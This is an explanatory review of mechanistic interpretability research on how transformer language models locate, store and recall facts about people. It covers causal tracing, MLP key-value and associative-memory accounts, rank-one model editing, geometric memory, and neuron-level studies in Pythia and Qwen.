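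Many researchers prefer the *logit difference*, which for a swap between Obama and Trump would be the logit of "Michelle" minus the logit of "Melania". In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the special importance of the last subject token, the best-known part of the original result, was partly due to the choice of measure. When they swapped names, the effects at the last subject token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the name by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference.

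Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference also rises when a patch merely damages the model and lowers the logit of the wrong answer. Before concluding that a patch restored a fact about Obama, researchers should check that the logit of "Michelle" itself went up.

### Facts that do not fit the average

To describe what a model has stored about one person, a researcher needs traces of that person's facts, which can look quite different from the average trace. Meng and colleagues show several such cases. When GPT-2 XL places the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the important token is "Mitsubishi", and the last token of the name has little effect. When it says where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame", so the model may well be guessing from a French title rather than recalling the fact. In another case, no part of the name was decisive, and the model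 seems to have inferred from the word "performing" in the prompt that the person might play the piano.

The best layer also varies between statements. When the researchers picked the most effective layer for each statement, restoring one vector at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5% on average. This was about 11 points above the corrupted run, compared with 8.7 points when they used layer 15 for every statement. Some of the difference is luck, since the highest of 48 layer scores can never be lower than the score at a fixed layer. But Hase and colleagues also found wide variation in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They traced 652 facts individually, and many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that averaged traces had suggested for editing. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

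### Damaging the question instead of the name

Causal tracing can only track the information that the researcher removed. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) left the name intact and added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "is a citizen of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". The strong effects moved to the last relation token. Averaged over all layers, restoring the MLP there had an effect of 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, compared with 0.04 at the last subject token in both models. In Llama 2, the effect was also largest at the last relation token, but it was only 0.06 points.

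Much of this follows from the experiment's design. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Marco Reus is a citizen of", corrupting the relation tokens leaves the vectors at "Reus" unchanged, and restoring those vectors has no effect. The last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where we would expect strong effects in any trace. The experiment does show that the original traces, which damaged only the name, give an incomplete picture of recall, but it does not show that the relation tokens store facts about Reus.

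In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also converted the vector at the last relation token into a ranking of vocabulary words after each layer, and counted how many of the top 50 words belonged to a list of 200 typical answers for that relation, such as countries for citizenship. In GPT-2 XL, the count rose until about layer 36 of 48, and blocking MLP layers reduced it far more than blocking attention did. Part of the process therefore seems to gather answers of the right kind, and this part depends more on the question than on the person. If "Germany" becomes more likely at the end of the prompt, the model may be making countries in general more likely, as it would for anyone.

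### Why a restored answer does not locate a store

A high score means that the restored vector is sufficient for the rest of the network to produce the answer. It doesn't show that the fact is stored at that point. For example, restoring the whole name before the first layer fully recovers the answer, and so does restoring the last position after the last layer, where the prediction is already finished. Tracing finds points along the path through the layers from the name to the answer.

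Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a restored vector includes what every layer below it computed in the clean run. They use a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects both words adds "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back. Restoring only the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still corrupted. The trace therefore misses a component that the circuit needs. The same could happen with "Barack" and "Obama" if the model has to combine the two names before it can retrieve anything.

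The researcher can also run the experiment in reverse, putting a corrupted activation into an otherwise clean run and checking whether the answer disappears. This tests whether the activation is *necessary*. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, it finds both the head and the neuron, but it can still miss components that have a backup. Neither test can replace the other, and causal tracing as Meng and colleagues designed it tests only for sufficiency.

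Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing MLP weights, to support the claim that a fact is stored in the layers where restoring activations is enough to recover it. However, Hase and colleagues found that a fact's causal trace does not predict which layer is best to edit.

Causal tracing is no better at distinguishing stored facts about a person from a model of that person's mind. Suppose a network predicted Obama's opinion of a new law by running a model of him at the position of his name. Restoring the vector at that position would recover the prediction, just as it recovers the prediction of his wife's name. The trace would show that the prediction depends on information at "Obama", but not whether that information was a list of attributes or something that reasons as he would.

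### Replications on other models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the original numbers are mainly of historical interest. The broad pattern has held up in many later models, though researchers disagree about the role of attention. Meng and colleagues had already found the same MLP effect at the last subject token in GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, but attention in the first few layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that networks with fewer layers have to gather the parts of a name within one or two layers.

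Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token had the strongest effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers stood out, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in those layers.

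Other experiments by Choe and colleagues make this less certain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they froze the attention layers that had the most concentrated effects, holding them at their corrupted values. The restoration effect fell by only 8%, compared with 84% when they froze the corresponding MLP layers. They then set the outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last subject token to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention layers reduced this number substantially. They trust the zeroing experiment more because information can flow around a frozen attention layer by other routes.

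But early attention also carries information about "Barack" to the position of "Obama". Without it, the model has only a surname and may fail to retrieve the fact, regardless of where the fact is stored. Restoring early attention could help by recombining the two names. The results for Qwen are therefore compatible with attention assembling the name and MLP layers supplying the facts. The freezing experiment fits this explanation better than one in which attention stores the facts.

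Causal tracing can be impossible in small models. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) tried it with a Space Needle prompt on six models from the open Pythia family. Five gave "Seattle" almost no probability even in the clean run, so there was no correct answer to restore. In the largest, with 12 billion weights, restoring any one of the name's three tokens in the earlier layers recovered much of the answer. The effect was spread over many layers without a clear trend. This is only one prompt, but it is another case in which the last token of the name did not stand out.

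A 2026 replication tested a different kind of language model, the *masked diffusion model*, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. Each position can use the text on both sides, so every token of "Barack Obama", not just the last, can draw on the whole name and the question. There is therefore no obvious reason for the last token to matter most.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that causal tracing also points to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token in diffusion models. They compared two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B respectively. They added eight blanks to each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first blank in a single pass. All four models showed a strong effect there in those layers. Dream could have inherited this pattern,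 because its developers started from Qwen's weights, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. Two other methods, one of which switched off MLP layers, pointed to the same region in both diffusion models.

However, the effect was weaker in the diffusion models. Traces tend to be sharper when a model gives a fact a higher probability, so Park and Jo compared facts to which the paired models gave similar probabilities. Among facts with a clean probability above 0.9, the best restoration recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama but 49% in LLaDA, and 93% in Qwen but 67% in Dream. For facts with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, it recovered 78% in Llama but 14% in LLaDA, and 77% in Qwen but 35% in Dream. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

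They restored MLP layers in windows of ten, as in the original study. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than a third of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28, so these traces locate recall less precisely than the original ones. The MLP effect was the main one, but Qwen2.5-7B and Dream both showed an additional effect from early attention layers, whose role is disputed. Choe and colleagues had reported the same additional effect for smaller Qwen models.

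## How MLP layers can store facts about many people

Causal tracing points to the middle MLP layers at the last token of a name, but it doesn't explain how the weights in those layers could hold facts about thousands of people. There are three main accounts. Each neuron could be a small record that pairs a pattern in the text with something to add to the output. The records could instead overlap, so every weight in a matrix helps store many facts. Or the facts could sit in the vector that represents the person, and the MLP could only pick out the one needed to answer the question.

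### Neurons as keys and values

MLP layers are also called feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote such a layer as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, and $f$ is a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero. Geva and colleagues call neuron $i$'s two vectors its *key* $k_i$, which determines the pattern the neuron detects, and its *value* $v_i$, which determines what the neuron adds to the output. One value can hold several facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball and that he played for the Chicago Bulls.

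Any MLP of this form fits the formula, whatever it has learned, so the formula alone is not evidence of a memory. Beckmann similarly notes that one can read multiplication by a single weight matrix as detecting a combination of inputs or as retrieving stored outputs. To tell the two apart, Beckmann suggests taking the absolute values of all the weights leading to an output feature and dividing the largest by their sum. A result near 1 means that a single input accounts for almost all of the total weight, as when "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball", while a result near 0 means that many inputs contribute. It is not yet known whether this ratio identifies real cases of retrieval.

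Geva and colleagues studied what neurons respond to in a model trained on Wikipedia text, with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They sampled ten neurons per layer and found the 25 training passages that best matched each neuron's key. Graduate students looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning. For example, one neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

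The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word matched the word that followed the best-matching passage. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched, perhaps because lower layers represent words differently from the output layer. In the upper layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical passage also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the whole layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron.

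This is good evidence that many neurons detect recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence that each one stores what follows its pattern. The published examples also concern words and topics, not named people. Later research has made the neuron-level account more plausible. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title, and Yona and colleagues found that suppressing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B can remove much of what the model recalls about one person.

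However, giving each person a neuron would use a lot of the model's capacity. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a neuron has 1,024 key weights and 1,024 value weights, so each person would take up 2,048 weights. The model has only 65,536 neurons, and presumably uses many of them for grammar and general topics. Sharing neurons between people would avoid this limit. Beckmann notes that "Michael Jordan" can be a direction spread over many neurons, since a weight matrix can associate any direction with an output such as "basketball".

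### The matrix as an associative memory

Meng and colleagues apply this idea to $W_{\text{out}}$, the second weight matrix of the MLP, written $W$ below. A key now means the whole pattern of neuron activity that a name produces, so no neuron has to be dedicated to one person. A value is now the vector that $W$ returns for that pattern. The matrix is a *linear associative memory* if $W k_i \approx v_i$ for every person $i$.

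Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores the sports of two athletes. The first athlete has the key (1, 0) and plays basketball, which has the value (1, 0). The second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and plays baseball, which has the value (0, 1). The simplest way to store both facts is to multiply each value by its key to make a matrix, called an *outer product*, and add the two matrices:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

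For the first athlete, this matrix returns (1, 0.6). Basketball correctly scores higher, but baseball still gets 0.6 because the two keys overlap. The second athlete gets (0.6, 1), where baseball is correctly higher and the overlap gives basketball the 0.6.

A better matrix corrects for the overlap. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys and the columns of $V$ the values. The matrix with the smallest total squared error is $W = VK^{+}$, where $K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes $K$ as far as possible. In this example it undoes $K$ completely:

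$$W = VK^{+} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

This returns exactly (1, 0) for the first athlete and (0, 1) for the second. The weight of −0.75 cancels the basketball output that the second athlete's key would otherwise produce.

### Changing one person's fact

Meng and colleagues used this account to derive an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The method finds a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns a new value $v_*$ for one key $k_*$ and otherwise fits the old facts as well as possible, by minimising $\lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$.

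The method assumes that the old matrix is already the least-squares solution, so that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector $\Lambda$, gives $\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$ for the new matrix. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top \quad\text{and so}\quad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

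Substituting this into $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The change to the matrix is the outer product $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, which has rank one. The vector $\Lambda$ points from the old output towards the new one. The output for another person with key $k_j$ moves by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_j$, so $C^{-1}k_*$ determines how much the edit affects each person.

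To switch the first athlete to baseball, set $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The old output was (1, 0), so it has to move by (−1, 1). For these keys, $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -0.75)$, and its product with $k_*$ is 1, so $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&0.75\\1&-0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

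It returns (0, 1) for the first athlete, whose stored sport is now baseball. It still returns (0, 1) for the second athlete because the dot product of (1, −0.75) and (0.6, 0.8) is zero. Using $k_*$ in place of $C^{-1}k_*$ would have changed the second athlete's output to (−0.6, 1.6).

The edit is this clean because the example has only as many people as dimensions. If a layer stores more keys than it has dimensions, no edit can leave every other output unchanged. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a real model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. They obtain $k_*$ by placing 50 random openings before the name and averaging the neuron activity at the name's last token. To find $v_*$, they search for a vector that, when the MLP outputs it at the name, makes the model give the new answer but barely changes the model's predictions after "[name] is a".

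Averaging the key over random openings makes it represent the person and contain little about the question. One key returns one value, so the value for Obama would have to carry his spouse, birthplace and religion, and some later component would have to select the relevant one. Meng and colleagues also suggest that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact, and that their outputs add up.

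### How many facts fit

Overlapping keys cause interference, but a matrix can tolerate a surprising amount of it. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many associations fit when the keys and values are random vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions. If the matrix is a simple sum of outer products, the score of the right answer for person $i$ is

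$$v_i^\top W k_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot v_j)(k_j \cdot k_i)$$

The 1 comes from the person's own fact, and the sum is interference from everyone else's. Two random vectors typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each term in the sum is about $1/d$ in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. With $N$ people, the terms add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays small while $N$ is well below $d^2$. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns could therefore store on the order of a million associations, reduced by some logarithmic factors. If all the keys had to be at exact right angles to each other, it could store only 1,000.

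A complete MLP with $m$ neurons can store up to about $md$ associations, again less logarithmic factors. In both cases, capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues found the same pattern in small trained memories when they measured how many associations these could store with at least 99% accuracy. No other design could do much better, because $N$ random associations with $M$ possible answers contain $N \log_2 M$ bits of information. For example, storing one of 4,096 possible answers for each of 4,096 people takes 12 bits per person, or about 49,000 bits in total.

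Nichani and colleagues also studied one-layer transformers that have to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. Such a model can store every fact if either its attention heads or its MLP has enough weights, and trained models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights. A network therefore doesn't have to keep facts in its MLP layers just to have enough space for them. During training, a simplified version of the model went through a stage in which its answer depended only on the relation. At that stage, it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of any country, much like the guesses that researchers have to filter out before tracing a fact.

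The keys for real names are probably not random, because vectors in language models tend to cluster. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the calculation to clustered vectors and found that capacity falls as keys and values become more crowded. They also proved that an MLP is equivalent to an associative memory of its own inputs and outputs after a correction for overlap. This generalises the step from summed outer products to least squares in the athlete example. The proof needs only a mild technical condition and would apply equally to an MLP that does arithmetic. Like the key-value formula, it shows that an MLP can always be described as an associative memory, but it doesn't show that a trained layer stores facts about people.

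The right answer also has to win by a clear margin, because attention passes the MLP a slightly distorted key. In the athlete example, the first athlete's sport leads by 0.4 with the summed matrix and by 1 with the least-squares matrix. Garcia and colleagues found that an MLP could store every fact correctly and still make errors inside a transformer until its margins were large enough.

They showed most directly that an MLP can hold facts by swapping one MLP for another. They trained a one-layer transformer on facts about books and their authors, using a frozen MLP that already stored those facts, then replaced that MLP with one that stored a revised list. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of changed facts, unchanged facts and paraphrases, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Replacing the MLP changed the facts the model recalled,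 but the researchers had put the facts in the MLPs themselves. The result therefore shows that a transformer can use facts stored this way, not that ordinary training stores them this way.

### Storing attributes in the person's vector

The calculations by Nichani and colleagues use fixed, random vectors for people. In ordinary training the network also learns these vectors, so they can carry information themselves. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found an example of this in models that had memorised a graph with many long paths branching from one central node. The training data contained every link between neighbouring nodes but complete paths to only some endpoints. The models could still write out the paths to the other endpoints.

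A lookup table of separate links would make this very hard to learn, because the model would have to chain many lookups without training on the intermediate steps. Instead, the learned vectors reflected how far apart the nodes were in the graph, even for nodes that had never appeared together. It is as if a model trained only on parent-child pairs gave cousins similar vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this *geometric memory*. Its retrieval is approximate, and they warn that it may produce false associations and make one fact harder to edit without affecting others.

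Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, developed a version for people with several attributes. Suppose every attribute has a code made of 1s and −1s, with (1, −1) for basketball and (1, 1) for American. The vector for an American basketball player stacks the two codes into (1, −1, 1, 1). When a question asks for one relation, the MLP computes the following for each entry $c$ of the vector:

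$$\max(0,\; c - g) - \max(0,\; -c - g)$$

The number $g$ is 0 for entries that belong to the requested relation and at least 2 for all the others. If $g$ is 0, the result is $c$, and if $g$ is 2 or more, both terms are zero because $c$ is always 1 or −1. For a question about the player's sport, the MLP therefore lets (1, −1) through and blocks the nationality. Its weights contain no information about this player or anyone else.

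Stacking codes is one way to add attribute vectors together, but a trained network could instead mix them across all its dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, for $N$ people and $R$ relations, vectors with $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions and an MLP whose width also grows only with $R \log N$ are enough. Every person still needs a vector, so the total number of weights is similar to that of an associative memory, and most of them are in the table of vectors. The MLP isn't essential, because a set of attention heads, one per relation, can make the same selection.

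### Tests of the geometric account in toy models

To test whether training produces this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues invented 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations and assigned the answers at random. With 16 relations, a one-layer transformer learned all 65,536 facts when its vectors had 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 1,153 that the proof allows for. When they fixed the subjects' vectors at random values and trained the rest of the network, it needed 512 dimensions.

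For each relation, a linear map could read the right attribute from a subject's learned vector almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map. Because the facts were random, they could not be predicted from facts about other subjects. When the researchers changed a vector just enough to swap one attribute for another, the model's answer about that relation changed to the new attribute, while its answers about other relations mostly stayed the same.

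In the most informative test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated new subject vectors that encoded them in the same format as before. With no further training, the frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy on the new facts. An MLP that stored the old facts in its own weights should have failed this test. The control model, trained with fixed random vectors, did fail, scoring close to chance.

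The errors a network makes when it has too little room also fit the account. With 16 relations and vectors of 24, 32 or 48 dimensions, 84% to 89% of errors were of kinds the account predicts. In 78% to 84% of all errors, the model gave an attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At 48 dimensions, the model gave 36% of the probability to the right answer and 34% to the same subject's other attributes. Wrong-relation errors of this kind made up 84% of errors in the model with learned vectors, compared with 39% in a control model with fixed random vectors and similar accuracy.

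Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance between the toy models' errors and the false answers of real language models, which may confuse one capital city with another. The resemblance is loose, because a wrong capital is the right kind of answer for the wrong country, whereas the toy models mostly mixed up facts about the same subject. That mistake was easy to make because all the relations shared one pool of answers, but a real model is unlikely to name a religion when asked for a spouse.

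With a small selector, a model can answer a question that chains several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", in one pass only if the person's vector contains the answers to every possible chain. With 16 relations, there are 256 chains of two steps and 65,536 chains of four. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, it can look up a new vector at every step, so the vectors need to contain only the direct facts. In the experiments, models that did this were nearly perfect on chains of up to four steps with 16 relations. Without intermediate answers, accuracy fell sharply as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew.

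Experiments on these toy models cannot test whether middle MLP layers add a person's attributes at the position of the name, as the usual account of recall holds. A one-layer transformer applies attention before its MLP, so nothing the MLP adds at the name can reach the final position. The model must either have the attributes in the name's vector from the start or look up the answer at the end of the prompt.

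A selector of this kind would also work on attributes that came from the prompt, if they had the right format. It could return "brave" for an invented Alice just as it returned "basketball" for Jordan. The use of one MLP for both a real person and a story character is therefore not evidence, on its own, that the network models either one's mind.

### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for readable attributes in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights. For each relation, they fitted a linear probe to predict the output vector for the answer's first token from the vector at a name. They tested the probe on names it had not been fitted to, ranking the whole vocabulary by similarity to its prediction. The score was the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer.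 It is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

The score for people averaged 0.69 at the best layer of each model, compared with 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. The best layer was usually well past the middle of the network. On T-REx, a public dataset that links Wikipedia text to structured facts, similar probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time in three of the models. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time.

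Some of this signal probably comes from guessing, because the relations for people included gender, main language, religion and country of birth, all of which a name can suggest. The score for people was already 0.44 before the first layer, where the network has not yet combined the tokens of the name. On T-REx, the probes for the two Llama models were right about 85% of the time on languages spoken, but 30% and 35% of the time on place of birth. Still, the score for people rose from 0.44 to 0.69 through the layers, so the network seems to make more of a person's attributes readable as it processes the name.

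The causal evidence for geometric recall comes from the toy models, and the evidence in pretrained models is only correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The probes show that attributes can be read from a person's vector, but not how they got there or whether a later component selects among them. The same probes would succeed if the middle MLP layers worked as associative memories and wrote Obama's attributes into the vector at his name. The two accounts could describe successive stages, with earlier MLP layers retrieving several attributes and later layers choosing one. Ravfogel and colleagues expect that the geometric structure may appear only in intermediate layers when a name has several tokens.

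### Predictions that separate the accounts

If individual neurons store the facts about individual people, silencing the right neuron should remove facts about one person and leave facts about everyone else intact. Yona and colleagues found neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that behave this way for many well-known people and places. But Shone and Dunlap found that errors usually require changes to many neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally store facts this way.

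If the whole matrix is an associative memory, damage should spread from one person to another. In the athlete example, silencing the second neuron turns the second athlete's key into (0.6, 0), and the least-squares matrix then returns (0.6, 0). The matrix now returns basketball for the baseball player, because the damaged key resembles the other athlete's. On this account, researchers should also be able to use the term $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_j$ to predict whose facts an edit will disturb, and by how much.

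If the facts are in the person's vector, the MLP that selects among them should keep working when researchers supply vectors for new people. Damaging the MLP should impair one relation for everyone, such as birthplace, while sparing other facts about the same people. An overloaded model should tend to confuse attributes of the same person. In ordinary language, this would be most noticeable between relations with the same kind of answer. For example, the model might give the city where someone died when asked where they were born.

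## Finding the neurons and layers that identify a person

A network has to work out which person a text is about before it can recall facts about them, wherever those facts are stored. The token "Jordan" could refer to the basketball player Michael Jordan, the actor Michael B. Jordan or the country. "Michael" alone narrows the options even less. The network has to combine the tokens, which takes more than adding up what each one suggests.

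Suppose that every first name and every surname had a score for basketball, and that a person's total $s$ was the sum of the two. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both need high totals. But if we swap their surnames, the two new totals use the same four scores:

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both totals on the left are high, at least one on the right must be high too, so the network would classify Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan as a basketball player.

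To avoid this, some part of the network has to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either one alone. A single neuron could do this by computing $\max(0,\,M + J - 1)$, where $M$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for every other name. Researchers looked for neurons like this in 2023 and did not find any. In 2026, Yona and colleagues found neurons that seem to identify particular people, but the evidence is strong in only one family of models.

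### How Pythia joins names and looks them up

*Fact Finding* is a 2023 series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It examines how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave an example about golf and then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

The team kept an athlete only if the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, but this doesn't exclude every guess. If the model picked one of three sports at random for 1,000 athletes whose sport it hadn't stored, it would be right about 333 times, and the threshold would remove only those correct guesses with a probability of 50% or less.

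Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 (counting from 0) copy the first name to the position of the surname. This combines the tokens without retrieving any facts. For two-token names, the result is roughly the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. First names and surnames use different directions, so "Duncan" as a first name is represented differently from "Duncan" as a surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the person's sport.

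The researchers checked this account by simplifying the model and measuring how often it still answered correctly. They used only athletes the full model had got right, so its accuracy was 100%. When they replaced layers 16 onwards with a linear classifier, accuracy fell only to 98%. They then also removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards, which left little more than a stack of MLP layers. Accuracy was still 94% when they kept enough of those layers, and 85% when they stopped after layer 6.

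The sport was almost as easy to read when the model was given only the athlete's name. Pythia therefore seems to look up an athlete's sport whether or not the text is about sport, as the usual account of recall predicts. The lookup gives nearly the same result in any text that contains the name, so it can't track a person's changing beliefs.

### Testing for neurons that recognise one athlete

Google DeepMind tested three predictions of the simplest explanation of the lookup, and all three failed. Under that explanation, many neurons work in parallel, each detecting the combined tokens of a name and adding all the facts the model has stored about that person.

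If each neuron works directly from the tokens, the five MLP layers shouldn't need one another's output. The researchers replaced the signal from one of these layers to another with its average value, without changing what reached the later attention heads. Performance dropped, especially when the signal came from layer 2. This is fairly weak evidence against neurons working directly from the tokens, because layer 2 might only make the same change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might rely on that change.

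The idea also predicts that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could recall, set the neurons in layers 2 to 6 to their average values one at a time, and measured the effect on each answer. Mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covers only one athlete, and other neurons may have compensated for the one that was changed.

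The remaining test measured how far a neuron's activation $f$ depends on the combination of names:

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) - f(\text{Keith Jordan}) - f(\text{Michael Smith}) + f(\text{Keith Smith})$$

This quantity is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for a neuron that responds only to the full name, 0 for one that adds up the two names, and −1 for one that responds equally to either name. For the neurons that directly affect the sport answer, the researchers calculated how much of this quantity arose in the neuron itself and how much was already present in its input. The median share from the neuron itself was only about 23%, so earlier layers had done most of the combining. The researchers found this persuasive but warned against relying heavily on such a complicated experiment.

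The researchers also tested a two-step explanation, in which the first few MLP layers scramble each name into a nearly unique vector, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers match that vector to a sport. If the early layers only scrambled names, the sport would be unreadable until the matching began, but it became steadily easier to read, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling would also treat real athletes and random combinations of names alike, but the MLP outputs were larger for real athletes.

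Still, the layers did break up the simple sum of first name and surname. Most MLP outputs scored 60% to 70% on a scale where 0% means that an equation like the one for Jordan and Duncan holds exactly and 100% means that no trace of the sum remains. The researchers concluded that the strict version was false and that a looser one might be partly true but was very hard to test.

The search did find one neuron with a recognisable role, number 6045 in layer 5. It responds more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Setting it to its average value raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron responds to a sport, not a person, and it is also active on text that has little to do with baseball, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links" and "goal" in "football goalkeeping".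 A reader of the post suggested that the neuron also suppresses American football, and that it is active on "goal" because goalkeeping is a sign that "football" means soccer.

The researchers never found an explanation at the level of neurons. They advise others to treat the early MLP layers as a lookup table that turns a name into a vector, and to study what that vector contains and how later layers use it. They argue that memorised facts give a network little structure to use, since knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help it learn that George Brett plays baseball. Their data may also have been too limited, because they had only 1,500 facts to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, and those neurons must also store many facts unrelated to these athletes.

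### Ranking neurons by how steadily they respond

Yona and colleagues searched directly for neurons that each identify one person, place or thing. They call these neurons *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They tested 200 popular entities, including 48 people, 82 places and many films. The people include a few gods and legendary figures, such as Thor and King Arthur.

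For each entity, they measured every MLP neuron at the last token of the name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They compared each activation $a$ with the neuron's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 general prompts:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They then calculated a stability score across the prompts about that entity:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

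The neuron with the highest score in the whole model became the candidate entity cell. For example, a neuron with $z$ values of 10 and 12 on two prompts about Trump has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with values of 20 and 4 has a higher mean, 12, but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores only 18.

Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can also score high by chance. A neuron with unremarkable values of 2.00 and 2.01 would score about 800 because they happen to be nearly equal. The score also doesn't measure whether a neuron responds to other people, so a neuron for politicians in general could rank first for Trump.

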